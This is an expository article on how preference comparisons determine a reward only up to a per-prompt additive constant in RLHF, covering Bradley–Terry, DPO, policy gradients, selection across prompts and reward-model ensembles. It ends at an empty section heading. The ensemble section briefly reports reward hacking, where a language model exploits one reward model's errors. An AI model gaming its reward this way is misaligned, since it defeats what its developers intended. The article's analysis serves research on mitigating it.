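# The normalisation constant in learning from preferences: why comparisons fix a reward only up to an additive constant

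## Comparisons, rewards and probability distributions

Learning from preferences trains a machine-learning system on human judgements of the form "this output is better than that one". Its best-known use is in language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, has it write pairs of responses to the same prompt, and asks human annotators to pick the better response in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from those picks to give every response a number, its reward. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

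Choices between two responses give information about the difference between their rewards, but not about the level of either one. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt, for example, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This makes no difference to much of what developers do with rewards, but it matters when someone wants to read a reward as the logarithm of a probability, because probabilities must add up to one and that requirement fixes the level of the rewards. Statisticians call the quantity that sets this level a normalising constant.

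### Why annotators compare instead of grading

If a developer asks annotators for grades, say from 1 to 5, one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. Comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgements of short video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In a narrower controlled test, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

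People can also often tell a good text answer from a bad one without being able to write the good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. He also warns that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A developer could learn from two grades of 1 that both responses were bad, but not from a choice between them.

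Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone reduces this data to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response for training.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators disagree with one another, and with themselves on another day, so a reward model has to predict how often one response wins, which takes a choice rule: a formula that turns two rewards into a probability. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two responses, and r(x, A) for the reward of A. Then

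P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

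The same rule has a second form, which matters more for what follows. Give each response a positive weight w equal to exp(r), the exponential of its reward. Then

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by w(A) gives 1 / (1 + w(B)/w(A)). This is the first form, because w(B)/w(A) equals exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Luce's choice rule extends the ratio form to any number of options. The chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the options on offer, so the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. These chances depend only on the proportions between weights, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the weights are unique only up to a common factor. A reward is the logarithm of a weight, so multiplying every weight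 by the same factor adds the same constant to every reward.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a closely related model of paired comparison in 1927, and Ernst Zermelo found the formula used here at about the same time while working on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived the general rule from an axiom about choice.

Annotators may not behave as the formula requires. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) treat the right choice rule as essentially an empirical question. Christiano's team modified the Bradley–Terry rule by assuming that 10% of answers were random. They did this because the rule's probability of picking the worse option shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, whereas people keep making mistakes at some constant rate.

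### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer on top. The network reads the prompt and the response, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the last token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) into a single number. At first the numbers are arbitrary. Training makes them useful by lowering a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the annotators' choices. For one comparison the loss is

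loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

with natural logarithms here and throughout. In words, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the annotator actually did. Its name is the cross-entropy loss, and fitting a model by minimising its average over the data is the same as fitting by maximum likelihood.

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1.79 and B a reward of 1.10. The corresponding weights are 6 and 3, so the predicted probability that A wins is 6/9, or two thirds. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log(2/3), about 0.405. If the annotator picks B, the less probable outcome, the loss is −log(1/3), about 1.099, and the next training step moves the two rewards closer together.

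Suppose that, over many comparisons, A wins two times in three. The average loss with these rewards is 0.6365, and no other pair of rewards can do better. The loss never falls to zero because the choices are noisy. A model that gave A and B equal rewards would have an average loss of 0.6931. The difference, 0.0566, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the actual win rates, two thirds and one third, from the equal model's prediction of one half each. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. More generally, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, minimising the logistic loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the annotators' choices and the model's predictions.

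### From weights to probabilities

A probability distribution over responses gives each possible response a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Any list of positive weights with a finite total becomes a distribution when each weight is divided by that total. The total is called the normalising constant, or partition function, and is usually written Z. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A and B from above and a third, C, whose reward is 0.

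| Response | Reward | Weight exp(r) | Probability | Log of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| B | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The weights total 10, so Z = 10. Each entry in the last column is the reward minus 2.30, which is log 10. The general relation is

log p(y) = r(y) − log Z.

Each outcome's log-probability is therefore its reward minus the same constant, log Z, so any two outcomes differ by the same amount in log-probability as in reward. Z depends on the weights of all the outcomes. If the weight of C rises from 1 to 91, Z rises from 10 to 100 and the probability of A drops from 0.6 to 0.06, but A still beats B two times in three.

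Some outcomes, such as a person's height or the brightness of a pixel, vary continuously. Any exact value then has probability zero, so we replace the list of probabilities with a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of landing in that interval. The total area is one, so Z becomes an integral instead of a sum. A density can exceed one (a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that range), so its logarithm can be positive. Below, "log-density" means the logarithm of either a probability or a density, since the argument about the constant is the same for both.

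A language model is a probability distribution of this kind. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) defines it as a mapping from contexts to probability distributions over possible generations. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every response it could write, and these probabilities sum to one. Running the model draws one response from that distribution. A reward model outputs a number for each response, but nothing in its construction makes the exponentials of those numbers sum to one or any other fixed amount.

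### What the language model is trained to do

The last stage of RLHF uses the reward to change the language model. If the developer simply maximised the average reward, the model would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before preference training. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model under training gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference model gives to it. For each prompt the developer maximises

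average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually optimise this objective by reinforcement learning, sampling responses and making the well-rewarded ones more likely. It also has an exact solution:

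π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y. The best model takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the total is one.

Rafailov and colleagues give the short derivation in an appendix. Dividing the objective by β and changing its sign turns the task into minimising the average, over responses from π, of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this is the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The weights in the denominator are positive but need not sum to one. Dividing them by Z(x) gives a distribution, q, and leaves a separate term, so the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reward and the reference model but not on π, so training can affect only the KL term. That term reaches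 its minimum of zero when π equals q, which is the solution above. The result assumes that π can be any distribution; a real network with finite training only approximates this solution.

In the three-response example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1. Multiplying these by the weights 6, 3 and 1 gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Their sum, 2.6, is Z(x), and dividing by it gives the trained model's probabilities, about 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. Halving β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Z(x) differs from the Z in the table because each term includes a reference probability and the reward is divided by β. The resulting distributions are the same when β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability.

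Z(x) is quick to compute when there are only three responses. For a language model, the sum runs over every text the model could write, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each. Reinforcement learning does not require computing the sum, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, it cancels.

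The loss that trains a reward model depends only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of those rewards leaves it unchanged. In a probability density, the absolute values matter as well as their relative sizes, because the values must total one.

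## Why comparisons fix only differences in reward

With finite data, any estimate of a reward contains sampling error. To separate that error from the missing constant, assume that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and have compared every pair of responses to a prompt so many times that we know each choice probability exactly. Even then, the probabilities leave one additive constant per prompt undetermined. They determine everything else about the reward, and both claims have short proofs.

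### A shift changes no choice probability

Let r be a reward, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Define a second reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses A and B,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference in rewards, so its predicted probability for each pair is the same under r and r′. Zhao (2026) gives this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

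Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability σ(1), or 0.731, and A beats C with probability σ(2), or 0.881. Adding 100 to every reward leaves both probabilities unchanged. In the ratio form of the model, this multiplies every weight by e^100, which cancels between numerator and denominator.

Two rewards that differ only by an additive constant have the same comparison loss on every dataset, so training on that loss cannot favour either. If p is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, raising the chosen response's reward lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, and raising the rejected response's reward increases it at the same rate. Raising both by the same amount therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Some reward models have a bias in the last layer, a single number added to every output. The comparison loss never changes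 this bias from its starting value, although another part of the training objective, such as a penalty on large parameters, may do so.

### Equal choice probabilities imply a shift

For the converse we need the fact that the logistic function is one-to-one: it rises steadily, so two different gaps in reward never give the same probability. We can therefore run it backwards:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)].

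The right-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. A win rate of 0.731 gives log(0.731/0.269), which is 1, and a win rate of 0.881 gives 2.

Now suppose that r and r′ give the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses to x. By the formula they have the same differences, so r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). Rearranging,

r′(x, A) − r(x, A) = r′(x, B) − r(x, B).

The left and right sides are the amounts by which r′ exceeds r at A and B, respectively. Since A and B could be any two responses to x, r′ exceeds r by the same amount, c(x), for every response.

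The proof also provides a recipe for recovering the reward. Pick any response, set its reward to zero, and read off the reward of every other response as its log-odds against the one you picked. With C at zero, the win rates above give 2, 1 and 0. With A at zero they give 0, −1 and −2, which is an equally good answer. A prompt with n responses has n − 1 gaps that the data determine and one level that they do not. (If some responses have never been compared, even through a chain of others, more than one number can be missing.)

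### One unknown constant for each prompt

The proof allows c(x) to differ between prompts. Suppose a second prompt has responses D and E with rewards of 5 and 3. We can add 100 to every reward for the first prompt and subtract 7 from every reward for the second without changing any predicted choice, even though A goes from 3 below D to 104 above it. Comparisons within prompts give no grounds for preferring either set of rewards, so a dataset with 40,000 prompts leaves 40,000 constants undetermined.

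An annotator could in principle compare responses to different prompts, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) allow in the theory and experiments of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Adding c(x) to the reward changes the predicted log-odds of a response to x₁ against a response to x₂ by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so a reliable win rate for such a pair determines the difference between the two constants. Once comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined.

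In their experiments on two datasets and six language models, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at selecting good responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The gain was largest where the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the preferences were simulated by scoring both responses with a "golden" reward model and choosing between them according to those scores, with some noise. Such a simulator can always rank a good recipe against a mediocre proof, but a person may not be able to. If the golden model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, the differences between its scores for different prompts would also be arbitrary.

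### When a reward exists at all

Both proofs assume that some reward reproduces the choice probabilities, which restricts what those probabilities can be. Three responses have three pairwise win rates but only two independent differences in reward, so any two of the win rates determine the third.

Write L(A, B) for the log-odds of A against B. If a reward exists, then

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0,

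because each of the three rewards enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens around a cycle of any length. In the other direction, suppose that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the sum is zero for every three responses. Set r(C) = 0 and give every other response its log-odds against C. Since L(C, A) is −L(A, C), the condition becomes L(A, B) = L(A, C) − L(B, C), which is r(A) − r(B). A reward therefore exists exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

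Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C pass the test because the log-odds of 1, 1 and −2 sum to zero. Now suppose that A beats C only 80% of the time and the other two win rates stay at 73.1%. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1.39, or 0.61, so no rewards fit. Most choices still put A above B, B above C and A above C, so the condition is much stricter than requiring a consistent order.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, give an example of circular preferences. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability t, which is not one half. If a reward produced these probabilities, the differences in reward from A to B, B to C and C to A would all be equal. These differences sum to zero, so each would be zero and t would be one half, which is a contradiction.

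Such a cycle can come from people who are individually consistent. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and one of them is picked at random for each comparison, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives all the responses the same reward, so it predicts one half every time. More data does not reduce its average loss to that of the true probabilities. Higuchi and Suzuki object on this basis that RLHF and DPO, which both assume the Bradley–Terry model, may not converge to what people prefer even with unlimited data. They prove that such preferences are possible, not that they are common. Whether or not the model fits, the best-fitting reward is fixed only up to an additive constant.

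Luce's axiom rules out these cycles. Under the axiom, the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. Let the weight w(A) of each response A be the probability that annotators choose it from the full set. The odds of A against B in a direct comparison then equal w(A)/w(B), so the odds around any cycle multiply to one and their logarithms sum to zero. If a second set of weights v gives the same odds, then v(A)/v(B) = w(A)/w(B) for every pair, so v must be w times a constant. This is Luce's result that his weights are unique up to a multiplicative constant. Taking logarithms makes the constant additive, which gives the converse proved above.

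### Rankings and other kinds of noise

The first proof does not depend on the logistic function. A random utility model assumes that an annotator gives each response a utility

U(y) = r(x, y) + W(y),

where W(y) is random noise, and picks the response with the highest U. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, use a model of this type to infer an expert's beliefs from choices, and cite Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice for it. Adding c(x) to every reward raises every utility by the same amount, so whichever response was highest remains highest for each draw of the noise. Economists have a rule for this: only differences in utility matter. It holds for any distribution of the noise and for any number of options.

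The noise need not mean that people are indecisive. In one derivation, Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each response and always chooses accordingly. The choices look random because we do not know which annotator will answer. If the biases follow independent Gumbel distributions (a skewed bell curve) with the same spread, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model instead:

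P(A beats B) = Φ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / (s√2)),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise on each response and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ is also one-to-one, so with s known the converse holds here too, and comparisons again determine the reward up to a shift.

The gaps depend on the choice rule. If s√2 is 1, a win rate of 0.731 means a gap of 0.62 in Thurstone's model and 1 in Bradley and Terry's. If A beats B and B beats C at this rate, Thurstone's model puts the gap between A and C at 1.23 and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.891, compared with 0.881 in the Bradley–Terry model. Win rates that satisfy the cycle condition for one rule therefore violate the corresponding condition for the other, but only slightly. Even if the other two win rates were known exactly, the discrepancy would reach two standard errors only after about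 4,000 comparisons of A with C.

Rankings carry more information per question than single choices, but none about the level. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C)).

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486. Adding 100 to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels from each fraction, so rewards of 102, 101 and 100 also give 0.486.

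### The scale of the noise

So far the size of the noise has been part of the choice rule. Give it a symbol, b, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / b).

The larger the noise scale b, the more random the choices for a given gap in reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with b = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with b = 10. The usual formula sets b to 1, and Sun and colleagues note that the utilities can absorb it. Setting b to 1 chooses units in which a reward gap of 1 means log-odds of 1. Choices alone do not show whether annotators see large differences in quality and judge carelessly or see small differences and judge carefully.

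If b is unknown, comparisons therefore leave two numbers undetermined for each prompt, a positive factor and a shift. Mikkola and colleagues make the same point about beliefs, which noisy choices reveal only up to the noise scale. They also give an example with known noise, in which an expert compares two outcomes under Thurstone's model and the utilities are the outcomes' probabilities. If the first outcome wins 60% of the time and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the probabilities is 0.253. The comparison fixes only this gap, but the two probabilities must also add up to one, so they are 0.627 and 0.373. A wrong noise scale would have given the wrong probabilities.

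Without noise, comparisons reveal even less about the reward. An annotator who always picks the better response reveals the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. Mikkola and colleagues prove this for rankings. If each weight in the Plackett–Luce formula is replaced by exp(r/b), then as b shrinks towards zero, the largest weight in each denominator dominates the sum. Every fraction therefore tends to one, provided that the ranking follows the order of the rewards. Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards preserves that order and so fits the data equally well.

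| Noise in the choices | Rewards that fit equally well | Alternative to (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Known scale | r + c | (102, 101, 100) |
| Unknown scale | a·r + c, with a > 0 | (120, 110, 100) |
| None | any strictly increasing function of r | (1000, 0.001, 0) |

The only information about the size of a gap comes from how often people pick the response with the lower reward, so there is little information when they rarely do. A win rate of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a win rate of 0.999 to a gap of 6.9. If A wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets.

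The noise scale may also vary between prompts. If annotators are more erratic on long technical answers than on short jokes, both a and c depend on x, and a gap of 1 on one prompt does not represent the same difference in quality as a gap of 1 on another.

### What a neural reward model recovers

Real reward models are trained on data that is far from ideal. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. To estimate a separate score for each of N players from randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as N log N. Reward modelling typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in only one pair, and this is far too few to estimate each response's reward separately.

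A neural network avoids this problem by sharing information between responses. Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response together. A network trained on some embeddings can then predict the rewards of others nearby. They prove that the network's predicted choice probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Inverting the logistic function as above shows that the differences in reward also converge over a large part of the embedding space. They summarise this result as convergence of the estimate to the real reward up to an additive constant.

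The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, that the network's size grows with the data in a prescribed way, and that few of the compared pairs have a nearly certain winner. The last condition is there because lopsided comparisons give a looser bound on the error in a reward gap. The bound has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p lies between the true and predicted probabilities that one response wins. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one response wins 99% of the time. The paper concludes that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

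The guaranteed rate of convergence can be extremely slow. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared error in the choice probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)k / ((1 + α)k + d)),

where k measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare near-certain outcomes are. With k = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the exponent is about −0.004. Doubling the data would reduce this term by 0.3%, and the logarithmic factors would grow faster than that for any dataset that anyone could collect. Actual reward models may learn much faster, for example if the reward depends on only a few features of the embedding, but the theorem does not establish it.

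The additive constant is a single number only if the data link different prompts. When every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, convergence of the choice probabilities ensures that only the reward differences within each prompt converge, so the constant can differ between prompts. Requiring the reward to be smooth does not prevent this, because adding a smooth function of the prompt to the reward leaves those differences unchanged.

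## When the missing constant is harmless and when it matters

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the predicted choices, because the constant cancels in any calculation that depends only on differences between those rewards. But it can change the result when a developer compares rewards across prompts, combines several reward models, adds up rewards over time, or checks a reward against a fixed number.

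### Choosing among responses to one prompt

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt x and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding the same constant c(x) to every response's reward doesn't change which response has the highest reward. Sun and colleagues point out that best-of-n sampling doesn't need the differences between rewards either, because any strictly increasing transformation of the reward picks the same response. They therefore also train ordinary classifiers to recognise good responses and use the classifier's output as the reward.

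The constant also cancels when a developer compares two language models by their average reward on the same prompts, because c(x) adds the same amount to both averages. If the models answer different sets of prompts, the difference between their average rewards includes the difference between the average constants of the two sets.

### The KL-penalised optimum

In the exact solution, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(c(x)/β). The new normalising constant is

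Z′(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) = exp(c(x)/β) · Z(x),

so the same factor appears in the denominator and cancels. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, adding 5 to every reward raises Z(x) from 2.6 to about 386 and leaves the probabilities at 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19.

Adding c(x) to the reward r(x, y) raises its average over responses drawn from π by c(x), because the probabilities in π sum to one. The objective therefore rises by the same amount for every π, and its ranking of possible language models doesn't change. This also holds for networks too small to reach the exact optimum and for penalties other than the KL divergence. Doubling the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β, which does change the probabilities.

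### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning moves towards this optimum in small steps. The basic method, the policy gradient, samples a response y and computes

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The average of this quantity over many samples is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. (The KL penalty can be treated as part of the reward.) A shift adds c(x) times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), and that average is zero:

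Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to one for every setting of the parameters.

The constant does, however, change the gradient estimate from each individual sample. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The model has one parameter, θ, with π(A) = σ(θ), and gives each response a probability of one half. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

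| Constant added | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 50.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average takes 100 samples with no constant and about four million with a constant of 100. With a constant of −0.5, a single sample gives the exact answer. A bad constant doesn't change the average, but it can make training impractically slow.

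Developers deal with this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several responses to each prompt and, for each response, subtracts the mean reward of the others from its reward. Both the reward and the mean contain c(x), so it cancels exactly in every sample. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, instead trains a second network to predict the baseline. That network has to learn c(x) for each prompt, and until it does, the constants add noise.

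### Selecting responses across prompts

A developer building a training set may have thousands of prompts with several responses each and want to keep the best 30% of the whole pool. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C to the first prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and responses D and E to the second have rewards of 5 and 3, so D and E are the two best. Subtracting 7 from the rewards for the second prompt makes A and B the two best without changing any predicted choice.

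Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scored all 1,512 responses, and the researchers averaged the human ratings of the 454 with the highest scores. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73.

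They trained versions of Qwen3, an open language model, on 6,667 pairs of responses from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, which has both ratings and preferences. One version learned from the preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. Another learned by regression, which minimises the squared difference between reward and rating. For each prompt, that squared error splits into an error within the prompt and the term

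(mean reward − mean rating)².

Adding a constant to the reward changes this term, so the regression determines the constant. To isolate the term's effect, the researchers trained a third version without it and a fourth with the mean ratings shuffled between pairs. Results for the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, are averages over five training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy on pairs within prompts | Mean rating of kept responses |
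|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 68.1% | 3.222 |
| Regression, shuffled means | 66.4% | 3.144 |
| Regression, no mean term | 65.0% | 3.162 |
| Bradley–Terry | 66.8% | 3.042 |

On the task where the constant does not cancel, regression beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 rating points (95% interval 0.124 to 0.244), which nearly doubles the gain over random selection. When the task was instead to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, where the constant cancels, the two models did about equally well, with a difference of 0.016 (interval −0.021 to 0.055).

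The missing constant accounts for only part of the 0.18-point difference. Like Bradley–Terry training, regression without the mean term leaves each prompt's reward level undetermined, but it selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than Bradley–Terry did. Restoring the correct means added another 0.06. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as the shape of the loss or the training settings, which the researchers tuned separately for Bradley–Terry.

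A second experiment tested the mean term more directly. The researchers trained on groups of four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts and tested on 1,123 others. With correct means, the 1.7-billion-parameter model selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than without the mean term and 0.111 higher than with shuffled means. The version without the mean term was worse at selecting across prompts but slightly better at ordering responses within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on a benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt.

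In principle, comparisons leave the level of each prompt free, but the levels that trained models learn are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six released reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and subtracted from each score the model's mean score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This keeps the order within every prompt and removes most of the information about how prompts differ. When responses were selected using the adjusted scores, the mean rating of those kept fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, with the largest fall for a model trained on pairs. If the levels had been meaningless, selection should have improved or stayed the same.

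A likely reason is that one network scores every prompt. If it learns from comparisons that correct answers beat incorrect ones, it will probably give high rewards to every answer when a prompt's answers are all correct. The loss doesn't require this, and the reward levels across prompts remain far from ideal. A perfect choice of how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing each model's order within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect ordering within prompts would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06.

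It is less clear that better selection produces a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained some models on data filtered by raw scores and others on data filtered by centred scores, and two automated judges found no difference between them.

### Accepting responses above a threshold

A fixed threshold depends on the level even more directly, since adding or subtracting a large enough constant makes every response to a prompt pass or fail. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes the Bradley–Terry model for human preferences between images, and it recommends reward models that score one image at a time because they give absolute assessments suitable for thresholding and filtering. Such a model can score an image without a second one to compare it with, but if its only training data are comparisons between images for the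 same prompt, those data don't determine what a score of 2 means. Zhao advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect in use.

The *Poolwise* experiments also show that the same threshold can keep a different share of responses on a new dataset. For five of the six released models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. The responses in HelpSteer2 come from different language models and may be better, which could explain some of the rise, but the scores alone cannot distinguish better responses from a change in the level of the scores.

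The developer can avoid this problem by setting a threshold on the difference between two rewards. If a response is accepted only when its reward exceeds that of a standard response to the same prompt by at least 1, the constant cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose an accepted response over the standard one at least 73% of the time. However, a response can pass merely because the standard response is bad.

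### Combining several reward models

Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can rank different responses best. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models that differed only in their random seeds, including those for the initial training on ordinary text, picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. A language model trained against a single reward model can exploit that model's particular errors, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers therefore combined five reward models into an ensemble, hoping that if one model overrated a response, the others would not.

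Combining reward models can go wrong because each model has its own constant for each prompt. Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and model 2 gives them 0 and 3. If we cautiously score each response by the lower of its two rewards, A gets 0 and B gets 1, so B wins. Now add 10 to both of model 2's rewards. A gets 2 and B gets 1, so A wins, although neither model's predictions about the annotators' choices have changed. Model 2 no longer has any influence, because its rewards are never the lower ones. Similarly, if the constants of three models are far enough apart, the median reward always comes from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and the median are meaningless unless the models' rewards are set to a common level.

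The mean is safer because the average of r₁ + c₁ and r₂ + c₂ is the average reward plus the average constant, which shifts every response to the prompt by the same amount. In the example, B wins by 1 under the mean both before and after the change. The researchers also tested subtracting the standard deviation between models from the mean. This brings the problem back, because differences between the constants change the standard deviation by amounts that can vary from response to response.

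Their solution was to add a small penalty to the reward-model loss, proportional to

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))².

If each response appears in only one pair, a flexible reward model can satisfy this without changing the difference between the rewards in any pair. For example, rewards of 102 and 100 become 1 and −1. With the levels aligned this way, ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members had separate initial training. They did not eliminate reward hacking, because the members sometimes made the same error. The minimum did worse than the other rules.

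Later designs mostly aim to reduce the compute needed to run several models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share one network except for small added parts, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models. The members of a shared-network ensemble can still have different constants. Averaging the parameters produces a single reward model with one constant per prompt, so there are no levels to align.

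### Episodes of unequal length

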